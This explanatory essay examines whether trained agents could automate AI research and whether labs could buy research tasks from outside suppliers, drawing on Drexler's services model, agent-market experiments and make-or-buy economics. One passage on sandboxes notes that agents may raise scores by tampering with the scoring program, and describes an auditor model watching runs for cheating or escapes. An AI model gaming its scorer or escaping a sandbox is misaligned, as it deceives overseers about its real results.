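# Can trained agents automate AI research, and can its tasks be outsourced?

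## What does AI research consist of, and what would automating it mean?

AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of developing better AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This work includes collecting data, devising algorithms and training procedures, designing better hardware and building tools for models to use. Laboratories also raise money, hire people and rent computers, but these activities are peripheral to the research.

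Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models, already give much of this work to their own AI systems. Laboratories could also buy or rent AI systems that other firms train for particular research tasks, much as they now rent computing power. How far either arrangement could go depends on what the work consists of, and a single small project shows most of it.

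### A small project, from question to adoption

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them in repeated steps. In each step, the model makes a prediction, a formula measures the error (the loss), and an update rule shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Training a large model takes a great many steps on thousands of chips, so a method that reaches the same loss sooner saves a lot of money.

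Suppose a small team wants to find such a method and has to choose where to look. The chips may sit idle waiting for data, the update rule may take steps that are too small, or much of the text may be repetitive. The team bets on the update rule, partly because an earlier result suggested it and partly because testing it would take few resources. Researchers call skill at such bets research taste.

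The team then designs the experiment by choosing a model small enough to train in under two hours, fixing a target loss, and deciding in advance how large a gain would justify going on. Someone writes the new rule into the training script and confirms that the unmodified script still reproduces the old results. Once the runs start, someone watches the loss and restarts a run when a chip fails.

Suppose the old rule reaches the target in 100 minutes and the new one in 97. A random number generator sets the initial parameters and the order of the data, so changing its starting number (the seed) slightly changes the training time. If runs of each rule have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 minutes, and a 3-minute gain could easily be luck. With eight runs of each rule, the difference between the averages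 has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2/8), or 1 minute, so a 3-minute gain is unlikely to be luck.

This kind of care seems to matter in practice. Prime Intellect, a company that had AI agents try to speed up model training, gave them a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves. Those runs cluster near the top of the results table, though abler agents may simply be better at both measuring noise and speeding up training. In 42 runs, the agents also discovered that the same recipe with the same seed still gives slightly different losses, because the chips do not calculate identically each time. The company had deliberately not told them this. This noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds, so a comparison on a shared seed can detect a smaller gain.

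A gain on a small model may vanish at larger scale or clash with another change to the training recipe, so the team repeats the test on bigger models, writes up the result and asks the people in charge of the main training run to adopt it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar process at the company, in which the goal is to get an improvement into a core model and a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

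The steps of AI research take very unequal amounts of time. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the research group Epoch AI asked researchers in 2024 to describe their work. They came up with hypotheses quickly and implemented them slowly, but they needed to do both. An agent that wrote all the code could therefore save researchers most of their hours, but they would still have to choose what to try.

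### Agents, environments and sandboxes

The team might give the comparison of the two update rules to an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. The agent edits the training script, starts a run, reads the error message if the run crashes, and tries again. An agent usually consists of a language model and a program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the output to it.

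The small model in the project is learning to predict text, while the agent has already been through its own training, which may have included tasks much like this one. A trained agent here means one whose skill at a kind of task comes from training on that kind of task. The usual method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The agent tries many times to speed up a training script, a program scores each attempt by how few minutes the script needs to reach the target loss, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

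For this to work, someone has to package the task as an environment, which consists of instructions, tools, data and a way of scoring the result. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, built seven environments by hand for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. According to the *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, each gives a person or an agent a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 chips, and a way to score progress. The update-rule comparison would be easy to package this way because its score is a time in minutes. It would be much harder to package the team's earlier decision to work on training speed, since no program can tell by the end of the day whether something else would have been a better use of the month. AI systems also help build environments. Toner and colleagues report that an employee of a leading AI company was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand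 of them, far more than he could have made alone.

An agent that runs its own code can delete files by mistake, or raise its score by tampering with the scoring program. Developers therefore put it in a sandbox, an isolated computer system meant to limit what running code can reach. For the sample project, the sandbox would hold the script, the data and a few chips, with no connection to the laboratory's main models. Prime Intellect added a separate language model to audit every run hourly, and switched the auditor off after hundreds of reports showed no cheating or escapes.

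### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

A laboratory runs many such projects at once, along with work that belongs to none of them, such as keeping the chips running. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) is a first attempt at a full inventory of this work, with more than 60 tasks in six phases. The O\*NET in its title is a database that economists use to look up the tasks and skills of about 1,000 American jobs, but it is too coarse to describe AI research. Under the nearest job title, computer and information research scientist, one task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could mean almost anything an AI engineer does.

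| Phase | Work in this phase | Examples from the speed-up project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing training speed as the question; dropping an idea after a poor first test |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Proposing the new update rule; fixing the target loss and the number of runs |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the rule into the training script; preparing the training text |
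| Run | Monitoring runs, keeping hardware healthy, keeping public services stable | Spotting a run whose loss has stopped falling; replacing a failed chip |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Separating the gain from the noise; comparing it with published results |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on the result; telling other teams that the main run will adopt the rule |

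Epoch AI split a task on its list in two whenever AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It made especially fine divisions among tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. It decided against sorting the tasks by stage of model development because "writing code for experiments" would have appeared several times.

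The list comes from a literature review and brainstorming, and Epoch AI presents it as a draft. It describes research as people do it now. Agents that share information differently may never need to write a memo, and AI systems might make progress by methods very different from those people use. The number of tasks left for people could therefore overstate or understate how far AI is from automating research.

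OpenAI has nonetheless used the scheme to sort the output of its internal coding agents by phase and type of work. In January 2026 most of that output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. The amount of output is a poor measure of value, since a decision may take one sentence and a training script thousands of lines. Still, the pattern matches OpenAI's own account, in which people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

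### Degrees of automation

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI systems automate it. At 0, the systems add nothing, and at 1, they are useful for an occasional lookup. At 2, they speed up parts of the task while a person leads the work. At 3, they do large parts of the task under close direction, but the person still makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, they complete most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising and approving. At 5, they need little or no human involvement.

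At levels 1 and 2, AI assists the team, as when a member asks a chatbot what an error message means. At levels 4 and 5, it automates a single task, as when the researcher asks for a comparison of the two update rules and gets back a sound one. Full automation would cover the whole process, with AI systems choosing training speed as the question, carrying out the project and deciding whether the main run should adopt the result. A laboratory could reach level 5 on fifty tasks out of sixty and still be far from full automation if the other ten include decisions that must be made before the rest of the work can proceed.

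These distinctions matter for reading companies' figures. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic estimates that AI systems work at or above the level "AI collaborates" in more than 90% of its work. That is level 3 of a six-level scale, where, in Epoch AI's wording, a person still makes the calls. Anthropic also reports that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase as of November 2026, but people could still be deciding what nearly all of that code is for.

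In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the team behind an open model for mathematics and search rated eleven kinds of research task by consensus on a similar scale of autonomy. They put two at level 4: experimentation and monitoring, and deployment engineering. They put the design of model architectures and of learning algorithms at level 2, where AI executes workflows that people have specified in advance, and the remaining seven at level 3. These are one team's judgements of its own work, but as in OpenAI's data, operations are well ahead of design.

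OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents still often fail at well-defined tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November they were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

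### Delegation inside a laboratory and purchase outside it

All of these figures concern delegation within a company. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* puts the ratio at 5.7 by November, but these were the company's own agents. Outsourcing means giving the task to an outside supplier, which may not work even when internal delegation does.

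If the team in the sample project asked an outside supplier for a faster update rule, it would have to explain its training setup, which may be a trade secret, and define success. It would then have to test the rule on larger models and fit it into a recipe the supplier had never seen. Specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it back in make up the handover work. Tasks given to an agent inside a laboratory need this work too, but that agent can read the codebase and the records of past experiments. The ZGCM-1 team says its agents could work with limited human intervention partly because they had shared context, reusable skills and integrated tools. Toner and colleagues say researchers at leading AI companies also know their own models well enough to choose tasks that suit them. An outside supplier would need substitutes for the shared context and the knowledge of the models, or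 would have to stick to tasks that need neither.

### Why forecasters follow the question

Unlike most work that machines might take over, AI research can improve the machines that do it. A faster update rule reduces the compute needed to train the next model, which may be a better research agent and may find further improvements. Toner and colleagues call this compounding acceleration. The computer scientist I. J. Good described this idea in 1964, when he wrote that building the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

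The loop could also stall. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks and take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. It names computing power as another limit. How much research speeds up overall depends on how severe such limits are. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. The camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve their disagreement.

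Forecasters have mostly relied on proxies. Some extrapolate the growth in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, to a level they judge sufficient for an automated researcher. Others extrapolate METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. Epoch AI objects that fine-tuning a small model is far from coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. With a list of research tasks, forecasters could at least see which parts of the job a rising score covers.

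If laboratories could buy the missing parts, they could automate research without waiting for one system that does everything. Whether this is feasible depends on three questions. Could a market supply trained agents for research tasks, given what they would cost to develop and how much a laboratory would have to reveal to use them? Does training such agents require letting them run any code they write and learn from the results, or would a restricted set of actions be enough? And can a laboratory separate its research tasks well enough to outsource them, when the reason for a task and the test of its success often lie elsewhere in the project?

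## How could a market for trained agents automate AI research?

The engineer Eric Drexler has made the fullest case for automating AI research with many limited systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he responded to a common picture of the intelligence explosion, in which a single machine keeps rewriting itself. He expected very fast progress to come more directly from developers automating one part of their work after another.

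### Development as a set of services

Drexler observes that AI advances through research and development, which consists of different technical tasks such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. He calls these tasks loosely coupled and says that none of them requires universal competence. For instance, a program that searches for architectures does not need to design chips. He reasons that if AI systems can take over any given set of human tasks, they can take over any task in AI research and, in the limit, all of them.

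Drexler uses "service" to mean a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Developing a new service is also a task, and its steps are familiar. A developer combines fairly generic components and training methods with existing parts, trains the result on data and a performance measure specific to the task, and revises it based on how it performs. AI systems can take over these steps one at a time without changing the overall process. As they do, people move from implementation towards describing tasks and judging results.

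AI development can speed itself up because it produces tools that it also uses, including systems that build AI systems and systems that carry out exploratory research. When either kind improves, the next set of products, including the next system-builder, takes less human effort to develop. Drexler sees no obvious bound on how much progress a given amount of human effort could then yield. One service produces a better version of another, and developers test it before it replaces the old one, so no system has to modify itself. Research groups already advance the field this way, with each doing only part of the work.

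Drexler also argues that combining the services into one self-improving agent would bring no advantage. The agent would need all the same abilities, and its builders would also have to integrate them tightly and make the agent autonomous. Anyone who could build such an agent would already have tools that speed up ordinary development, and could use them for that before building the agent.

This reasoning is stronger on what is possible than on when it would happen, since the tasks that are hardest to automate could still hold up the rest. Drexler also supports the claim of loose coupling mainly with examples. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied, in *Comments on CAIS*, that many complex tasks do not split easily into parts. (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services, Drexler's name for his model.)

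The argument doesn't require a market either, since one laboratory could own every service and run the whole loop itself. Drexler thinks automation is compatible with both arrangements, though he expects it to increase the advantages of proprietary tools and large corporate resources. If progress became very steep, the gaps between competitors could widen until one leader held most of the capability. He thinks research would be divided into much the same tasks with one supplier or many. The number of suppliers therefore depends on costs and prices, which his argument leaves open.

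Three decades earlier, Miller and Drexler (1988) had proposed agoric systems in *Markets and Computation*. These software systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, let programs trade information, access and computing resources with one another. In an economy, prices can coordinate many parties' local decisions so that they work for the whole, and Miller and Drexler thought prices could do the same in large computer systems. According to Agoric, which hosts the papers online, a companion paper gives algorithms for auctioning processor time and storage space. In a market for trained agents, buyers would pay for the programs' skills as well as the machines they run on.

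### How a sale would work

Suppose a laboratory loses a lot of time to training runs that stall or crash. It announces that it wants an agent that can find the cause of a failed run from the code and logs, then write a fix. It collects 300 past failures that its engineers have explained, publishes 100 of them and keeps the other 200 secret as a test. Suppliers turn the published cases into environments, add cases of their own and train agents on them. Each supplier then submits an agent with a price per job, and the laboratory runs all the agents on the secret cases.

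A failed fix costs the laboratory money, so it should add each bid's price to the expected cost of failures and choose the lowest total, rather than going by the highest score or the lowest bid alone. The winning supplier's revenue pays for its next round of training. If the laboratory lets the supplier see the jobs, the supplier can also use them as new training cases.

The table gives an illustration with invented prices. Whenever an agent fails, an engineer has to step in, at a cost of $200.

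| Agent | Share of jobs fixed | Price per job | Average cost of engineer's time | Total per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent, rented | 60% | $20 | $80 | $100 |
| Specialist | 85% | $50 | $30 | $80 |
| General agent after an upgrade | 80% | $20 | $40 | $60 |

At first the specialist is the better purchase at $50, and the laboratory would pay anything up to $70 for it. That ceiling is the general agent's price plus the value of the extra successes: $20 + (0.85 − 0.60) × $200. Suppose the specialist costs its supplier $10 per job to run and $400,000 to train. The number of sales needed to recover the training cost is

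N = training cost ÷ (price − running cost) = $400,000 ÷ ($50 − $10) = 10,000 jobs.

A laboratory with 2,000 failed runs a year would take five years to buy 10,000 jobs, but five such laboratories would take one year. If the general agent gets its upgrade after six months, the supplier will have sold 5,000 jobs to the five laboratories and recovered half its money. The ceiling price then falls to $20 + (0.85 − 0.80) × $200, or $30, so the supplier can make at most $20 per job and needs at least 10,000 more sales to recover the other half. Training a specialist is therefore profitable when the task comes up often, several buyers share it, and the specialist stays ahead of general models for long enough.

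The same arithmetic applies to Drexler's feedback loop. If another firm sells a service that halves the cost of training specialists, the break-even point falls from 10,000 jobs to 5,000, and suppliers can profitably serve tasks that come up half as often. Some of the newly profitable specialists may then reduce the cost of training further. The loop slows if the remaining tasks are rare or if each is unique to a single laboratory.

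Competition may also deter suppliers from training a specialist at all. If two suppliers train equally good specialists, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price approaches the $10 running cost, and neither recovers its $400,000. Before starting, a supplier would want a lead that rivals cannot quickly match, or a buyer that commits in advance to a certain number of jobs.

### Experiments with markets of agents

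Researchers have tested bidding among agents mostly inside single AI systems, with virtual money. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces the method to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s, in which simple rules bid for the right to post a message. Eric Baum later built the Hayek machine, which sells the right to act to the highest-bidding agent at every step. He named it after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices make use of knowledge that no central planner could gather.

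*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this scheme with language models. Each agent has a condition that determines when it takes part, instructions, a fixed bid and a balance of money. At every step, the agents whose conditions match the current state of the task enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward its action earns. The first agent in the chain pays its bid to the system.

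Each agent rewards earlier work by paying its bid to the previous agent. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 8, and a correct final answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 5 from the executor, the executor pays 5 and receives 8 from the verifier, and the verifier pays 8 and receives the reward of 10. Their profits are 3, 3 and 2, although only the verifier receives a reward from the task itself. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 8 while the other two still profit. Bad work by the planner or executor is penalized only over many tasks, as the agents that buy it run out of money and stop buying it.

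Between tasks, every agent pays rent, and those with negative balances leave the population. The system makes new agents by varying the instructions of rich agents and amending those of bankrupt ones. It sets a new agent's bid slightly above the highest competing bid in the first auction the agent can enter, which guarantees the agent one trial, and never changes the bid afterwards. Agents therefore do not judge what a job is worth to them, and an agent whose bid is too high for its abilities goes bankrupt.

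Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. They deliberately limited the starting agents, for example to one tool or to very short answers, and in most cases compared the population with one agent without these limits.

| Task | Measure | Comparison | Economy of Minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | Accuracy | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run |
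| Financial research | Accuracy | 45.0%, one unrestricted agent | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run |
| Open-ended scientific questions | Accuracy | 1.8% on average, a rival self-improving system | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run |
| Running a neural network on a specialised chip | Energy multiplied by delay (lower is better) | 43.1, one unrestricted agent | 39.3 |
| Moving data across a distributed system | Cost (lower is better) | 930, a rival program-improving system | 673 on average, 657 in the best run |

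The mathematics result is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Qi and colleagues report a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, but 57.0% is the population's best run. That run beat the single agent, but on average the population did worse than the single agent. The population did better on the tasks in the last two rows, which are closest to AI research because both concern the efficiency of computing systems. Both tasks also have a numerical score, which makes them easy to put on a market.

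The auction's own contribution is less clear. Without it, the population still averaged 48.0% on the financial questions, 4.5 points below the full system. The average fell to 26.0% without new agents made from bankrupt ones, and to 33.5% without variations on the rich ones. Trying out new instructions and keeping the ones that worked seems to have mattered more than bidding for each step. John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an account from Harvard's Kempner Institute, that the team plans to compare larger groups of agents with a single stronger model on equal computing budgets. That comparison would show whether the market is worth the computing it uses.

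The agents in this system cannot decline a job or lower a bid to make more money, so the experiment shows little about what independent suppliers would do. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, and they built a market in which agents learn to bid for profit. An agent buys a partly finished task, works on it and sells the result to the next agent. Its profit is the resale price minus the purchase price and the cost of running its language model. An earlier proof that such a market finds the best sequence of steps assumed that every agent competes with an exact copy of itself. Exact copies bid away all the profit, as the two equal specialists did in the example above, and Gemp and colleagues point out that nobody would then have a reason to take part.

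A lone bidder causes the opposite failure. In one test, agents represented translators between pairs of languages, and the market had to find a cheap route from one language to another. When only one agent could use a half-finished translation, it bid almost nothing. The agent that had produced the translation could not cover its costs and went bankrupt. This left the agents before it without a buyer, and the chain collapsed. When each step had several competitors with slightly different costs, the market found the cheap route. All four bidding methods worked with four competitors per step, but two of the methods did poorly with only two competitors.

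This suggests that a supply chain for research services is only as secure as the stage with the least competition. A firm that designs experiments may depend on a single buyer that can run them at scale. That buyer can hold down the price, and competition among designers would not prevent it.

Markets with adequate competition had mixed results. In a simulated news market, agents with access to different collections of documents sold evidence to an agent that wrote the final answer. The market answered 73.4% of questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for a single agent using the same small model and 78.8% for a single agent using a larger one. It cost about a tenth as much per question as the larger model. On another test, which required combining facts from several paragraphs, the market scored 85.0% and the single small-model agent scored 84.8%. The market was about eight times as expensive,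 including the cost of the model that assessed each agent's relevance.

Good bidding was also essential. When Gemp and colleagues replaced the best bidding method in the news market with a standard reinforcement-learning method, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 40.0%, below the single agent's. They had trained a small separate network to set each agent's bids because language models estimate their own costs and chances of success poorly, a point for which they cite Fradkin and Krishnan's *MarketBench* (2026). *MarketBench* also notes that older computational markets work when agents can price their own costs and constraints accurately.

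Language models also do not trade especially well on their own. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic economic experiments in which buyers and sellers both post offers, with language models in place of people. These markets approached the equilibrium price more slowly than human markets or never reached it, so the goods were less likely to go to the traders who valued them most. This is more of an obstacle to fully automatic markets than to markets in general, because people or purpose-built bidding programs could set the prices instead.

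None of these experiments tests the investment in the example, so they don't show whether sales would repay a supplier for training agents. In *Economy of Minds*, the agents are copies of one unchanging model with different instructions, and in the auctions of Gemp and colleagues, only the bidding networks learn. The results are relevant to how a market might choose among existing agents.

### Many specialists or one general model

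A market in which each research task has its own supplier makes sense only if specialists outperform a general agent. Drexler bases his case for specialists on how knowledge is organised. Much of organic chemistry has little to do with financial management, so people learn and practise the two in parallel, and he expects the same of machines. He also cites a translation system that contained thousands of small "expert" networks and passed each piece of a sentence to a few of them. The networks specialised during training, although no one had assigned them specialties.

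The translation example shows that specialisation is useful, but it is weaker evidence for using separate suppliers. The experts developed inside one system, which learned during training how to divide the work among them. A laboratory could get the benefits of specialisation this way without buying from a specialist firm.

Ngo goes further, arguing that AI services may share most of their requirements, just as people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. For example, repairing a failed run and writing a new training script both require reading code, following an argument and guessing what an unfamiliar program will do. If many services need such faculties, it would probably be cheaper to build one system that has them than to train each service separately. *Comments on CAIS* adds that a system able to learn new tasks as fast as people do would not need retraining for each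 one, and would no longer resemble a service in Drexler's sense.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected services to arrive first and integrated systems to later replace them at most tasks. Developers can often build a system sooner, and with less computing power, if they divide the problem into parts by hand. Once they have enough data and computing power, they tend to do better by training one system from input to final result, known as end-to-end training. Shah pointed to computer vision and language processing, where this had already happened.

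Drexler answers that combining everything in one system hides the complexity without removing it. A general system must still contain equivalents of all the services and a way to coordinate them, and separate components are easier to test and replace. This is a good reason for engineers to prefer services, particularly where safety matters, but it does not show that services would perform better. If training can find a better division of labour than people can design, buyers may accept a system they understand less well.

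Since 2019, AI development has mostly favoured starting from a general model. A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Developers then trained ever larger models on broad collections of text and adapted them to particular tasks at much lower cost. A 2023 retrospective on the report used invented numbers to compare this approach with automating each task from scratch. If each task costs $1 trillion to automate from scratch, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies will automate them gradually, the most profitable first. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion in total, and once the model exists, a great many tasks become worth automating at about the same time.

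For AI research, this would mean that automation advances less steadily from one task to the next and instead tends to improve at many tasks at once when a better general model appears. These improvements need not be sudden, since general models have become more capable gradually. The sample market showed this effect on a small scale when a single upgrade to the general agent removed most of the specialist's advantage. Such an upgrade could do the same to specialists in many other tasks at once.

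In 2023, Drexler also looked back at his report. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this weakened his argument against unified systems significantly, though not decisively. He still thought the services model described practice well, because developers were adapting general models to narrow roles through further training and instructions, and he believed the models' generality made this easier.

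One test in *Economy of Minds* appears to support specialised agents directly, but every agent ran on the same model, so the test compared broad instructions with narrow ones. Qi and colleagues added an agent with access to all the tools to the population that answered financial questions. Its descendants multiplied briefly and then dwindled to one, while agents limited to a single tool grew more numerous. In the news market of Gemp and colleagues, a group of small specialised agents competed with a larger model, and the group's answers were cheaper but worse.

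### What is left to sell

If all suppliers rent the same few models, each sells what it adds to them. A supplier might train a model further in environments that resemble the customer's work, connect it to data or tools that others lack, or compress it into a smaller model that does one job at a lower running cost. According to the 2023 retrospective, running cost was the main reason for specialists to survive. Someone buying document translation does not need a model broad enough to manage a company, and would rather not pay for one.

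Cheaper adaptation opens the market to more tasks but makes each of them harder to profit from. Suppose a supplier in the example can start from a rented model and train its specialist for $50,000 instead of $400,000. At the old price of $50 and the same running cost, it breaks even after 1,250 jobs. But its rivals can do the same, and competition will push the price down. Over 10,000 jobs, training and running the specialist now costs $15 per job instead of $50. Buyers get most of the saving, and a supplier whose product is easy to copy may not recover even the smaller investment. The agents in *Economy of Minds* are an extreme case because they are little more than written instructions, which a rival could copy for almost nothing. Private data, well-made environments and experience with customers' failures would be harder to copy.

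The owners of the general models have a stronger position. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few firms can do it, and a firm whose model falls far behind will sell very little. Those few firms set the price suppliers pay to use their models, and their next release may do a supplier's job without any adaptation. They also have the most AI research to automate, so the largest potential customers for a research agent already own the model it would run on. To sell to them, a supplier has to add something they could not add more cheaply themselves.

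## What would an AI laboratory buy, and what would it keep in-house?

To buy something, a laboratory has to find a supplier, agree terms, reveal something about its own work and check what it receives, as well as pay the price. Economists call the choice between producing something inside a firm and buying it from another firm "make or buy". Two possible purchases show how their theories of this choice apply to AI research. One is a faster training routine, which is code that does the same calculation as part of the existing training script in less time. The other is a new training method, such as an update rule that nobody has discovered yet.

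### The cost of using a market

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Within a firm, a manager can order a worker to move to another department even though no price has changed. Coase's answer was that using the market has costs. Buyers must find out prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to take direction within certain limits.

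Managing work inside a firm also costs money. As a firm takes on more work, its managers tend to make more mistakes and use people and equipment less well. Coase concluded that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or in another firm.

Suppose a supplier offers the faster training routine for $60,000. The laboratory would spend another $40,000 on finding the supplier, negotiating, reviewing security and fitting the code into the training script, bringing the total to $100,000. Its own engineers and agents could write the routine for $55,000, plus $25,000 for managing the work, or $80,000 in total. The laboratory would therefore make the routine in-house, even though the supplier's price is less than the total cost of making it.

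The new training method would also be hard to specify in a contract. A laboratory looking for a new method cannot list a year's experiments at the start, because each result affects the choice of the next, so it will want to redirect the work every few days. Coase observed that the longer a contract runs, the harder it is for the buyer to say in advance what the supplier should do, and he saw this as a reason to employ people instead of contracting with them.

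Rented AI agents weaken that reason for keeping work in-house. The customer pays for usage and can give new instructions at any time without a new contract, much as an employer can. A laboratory could therefore rent a general agent for work that it could not specify in a contract with an outside research firm. It would buy the labour, and its own staff would still direct the research.

### Dependence on one supplier

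In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) distinguishes generic assets, which many customers can use, from specific assets, which lose much of their value outside one relationship. Simple contracts usually work well for generic assets, but specific assets make the buyer and supplier depend on each other. As that dependence grows, producing within one firm gains the advantage over contracting, because no contract can cover every change in circumstances and either side may exploit the gaps.

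A faster routine for a common calculation on widely used chips is generic, so the supplier can sell it to several laboratories, and a dissatisfied laboratory can buy a different one. But suppose a supplier spends $300,000 training an agent to write routines for one laboratory's unreleased model. The agent is worth $500,000 to that laboratory and $50,000 to anyone else. Once the supplier has spent the money, it is better off accepting any offer above $50,000 than selling elsewhere, so the laboratory can demand a price below the cost of training.

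The supplier may also have more bargaining power. If the laboratory changes its model halfway through a training run and needs new routines within days, only this supplier has an agent that can already work with the code, so it can charge far more than the work costs. A laboratory that foresees this will want to own the agent. A supplier that foresees the first danger will ask for payment in advance.

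Experience with a customer's failures protects a specialist supplier from imitators, but it also ties the supplier to that customer. A supplier would do best with a skill that is hard to copy but useful to many laboratories.

### Selling information that the buyer has not seen

A new training method may fit into a few lines of code. A laboratory cannot tell what those lines are worth until the seller shows them, and by then it no longer needs to pay for them. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a fundamental paradox in the demand for information.

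Legal protection helps only partly. Arrow pointed out that using information tends to reveal it, that employees carry it from firm to firm, and that it is hard to define a piece of information in law precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. A laboratory could read about an update rule, develop a close variant and plausibly claim that its own researchers had thought of it.

Arrow suggested that buyers might rely on the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose one in ten of the methods that outsiders offer saves the laboratory $1 million and the rest save nothing. The laboratory would then pay at most $100,000 for a method it has not examined. Someone with good evidence that a method works has little reason to sell at that price, but people with worthless methods would gladly accept it. As sellers with good methods leave, the average value falls, and so does the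 price the laboratory will pay.

This problem is less serious for the faster training routine, because the supplier can run it on a test machine and the laboratory can measure its speed and compare its output with the old routine's without reading the code. The same approach works for a training method if a small test is convincing. The supplier could train a model on data from the laboratory and report the loss, keeping the method secret until the laboratory pays.

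The seller also learns about the laboratory's training setup and could use that knowledge in work for a competitor. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs observe in *Transformative AI and Firms* that risks to intellectual property have historically limited how much firms contract with one another.

In Arrow's analysis, large laboratories are also better able to bear the risk that research fails. Research may fail through bad luck or lack of effort, and an outsider can rarely tell which, so insuring a researcher against failure weakens the incentive to succeed. A large company can in effect insure itself by running many small projects and letting the successes pay for the failures, though Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. A small supplier working on a single method cannot spread its risk this way.

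The laboratory could take on the risk by paying the supplier's costs plus a fee, as armed forces often do when the cost of new equipment is highly uncertain. Arrow noted that such contracts have notorious side effects. A supplier of training methods would have little reason to stop an unpromising run early if it could pass on its computing bill.

### Contracts for an unknown discovery

A laboratory and a supplier cannot write a contract to deliver a method that neither can describe, even if they trust each other. They can agree in advance who will own whatever the research produces. Aghion and Tirole (1994), in *The Management of Innovation*, analysed how this choice affects the number and size of innovations. According to the summary of their result in *The ownership and financing of innovation in R&D races* (Fulghieri and Sevilir, 2001), ownership should go to the more productive side,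 but unequal bargaining power or a shortage of money can prevent this.

A simple model shows why ownership matters. A research firm puts in effort e and a laboratory puts in effort E. The chance of a discovery is αe + E, where α is the productivity of the firm's effort relative to the laboratory's. Each side bears a cost equal to half the square of its effort. A discovery is worth V, which is small enough to keep the chance of a discovery below 1.

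- If the laboratory owns the discovery, the research firm cannot charge for it afterwards and makes no effort. The laboratory chooses E = V, and the combined gain is V²/2.
- If the research firm owns it, the laboratory has to buy it. When they split the value equally, the firm chooses e = αV/2 and the laboratory chooses E = V/2. The combined gain is 3(1 + α²)V²/8.

The gain is larger when the research firm owns the result if α² exceeds 1/3 (α above about 0.58). The firm's effort can be somewhat less productive than the laboratory's and still justify giving it ownership, because two moderate efforts are less of a burden than one large effort. If nearly all the progress comes from the laboratory's data, chips and knowledge of its own models, α is small and the laboratory should own the result. Even when α is large, a research firm with no money may have to give up ownership because it cannot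 pay the laboratory to let it keep the rights.

Competition may lead a laboratory to keep more research in-house. Fulghieri and Sevilir modelled a race to produce an innovation between two pairs, each made up of a research unit and a customer that develops its discoveries. The customer is more likely to absorb the research unit when the race is more intense or the research is closer to a finished product, and less likely to when the unit is much more productive than the customer. By this reasoning, a laboratory would keep the final improvements to its next training run in-house and be more willing to fund outsiders who work on a speculative method.

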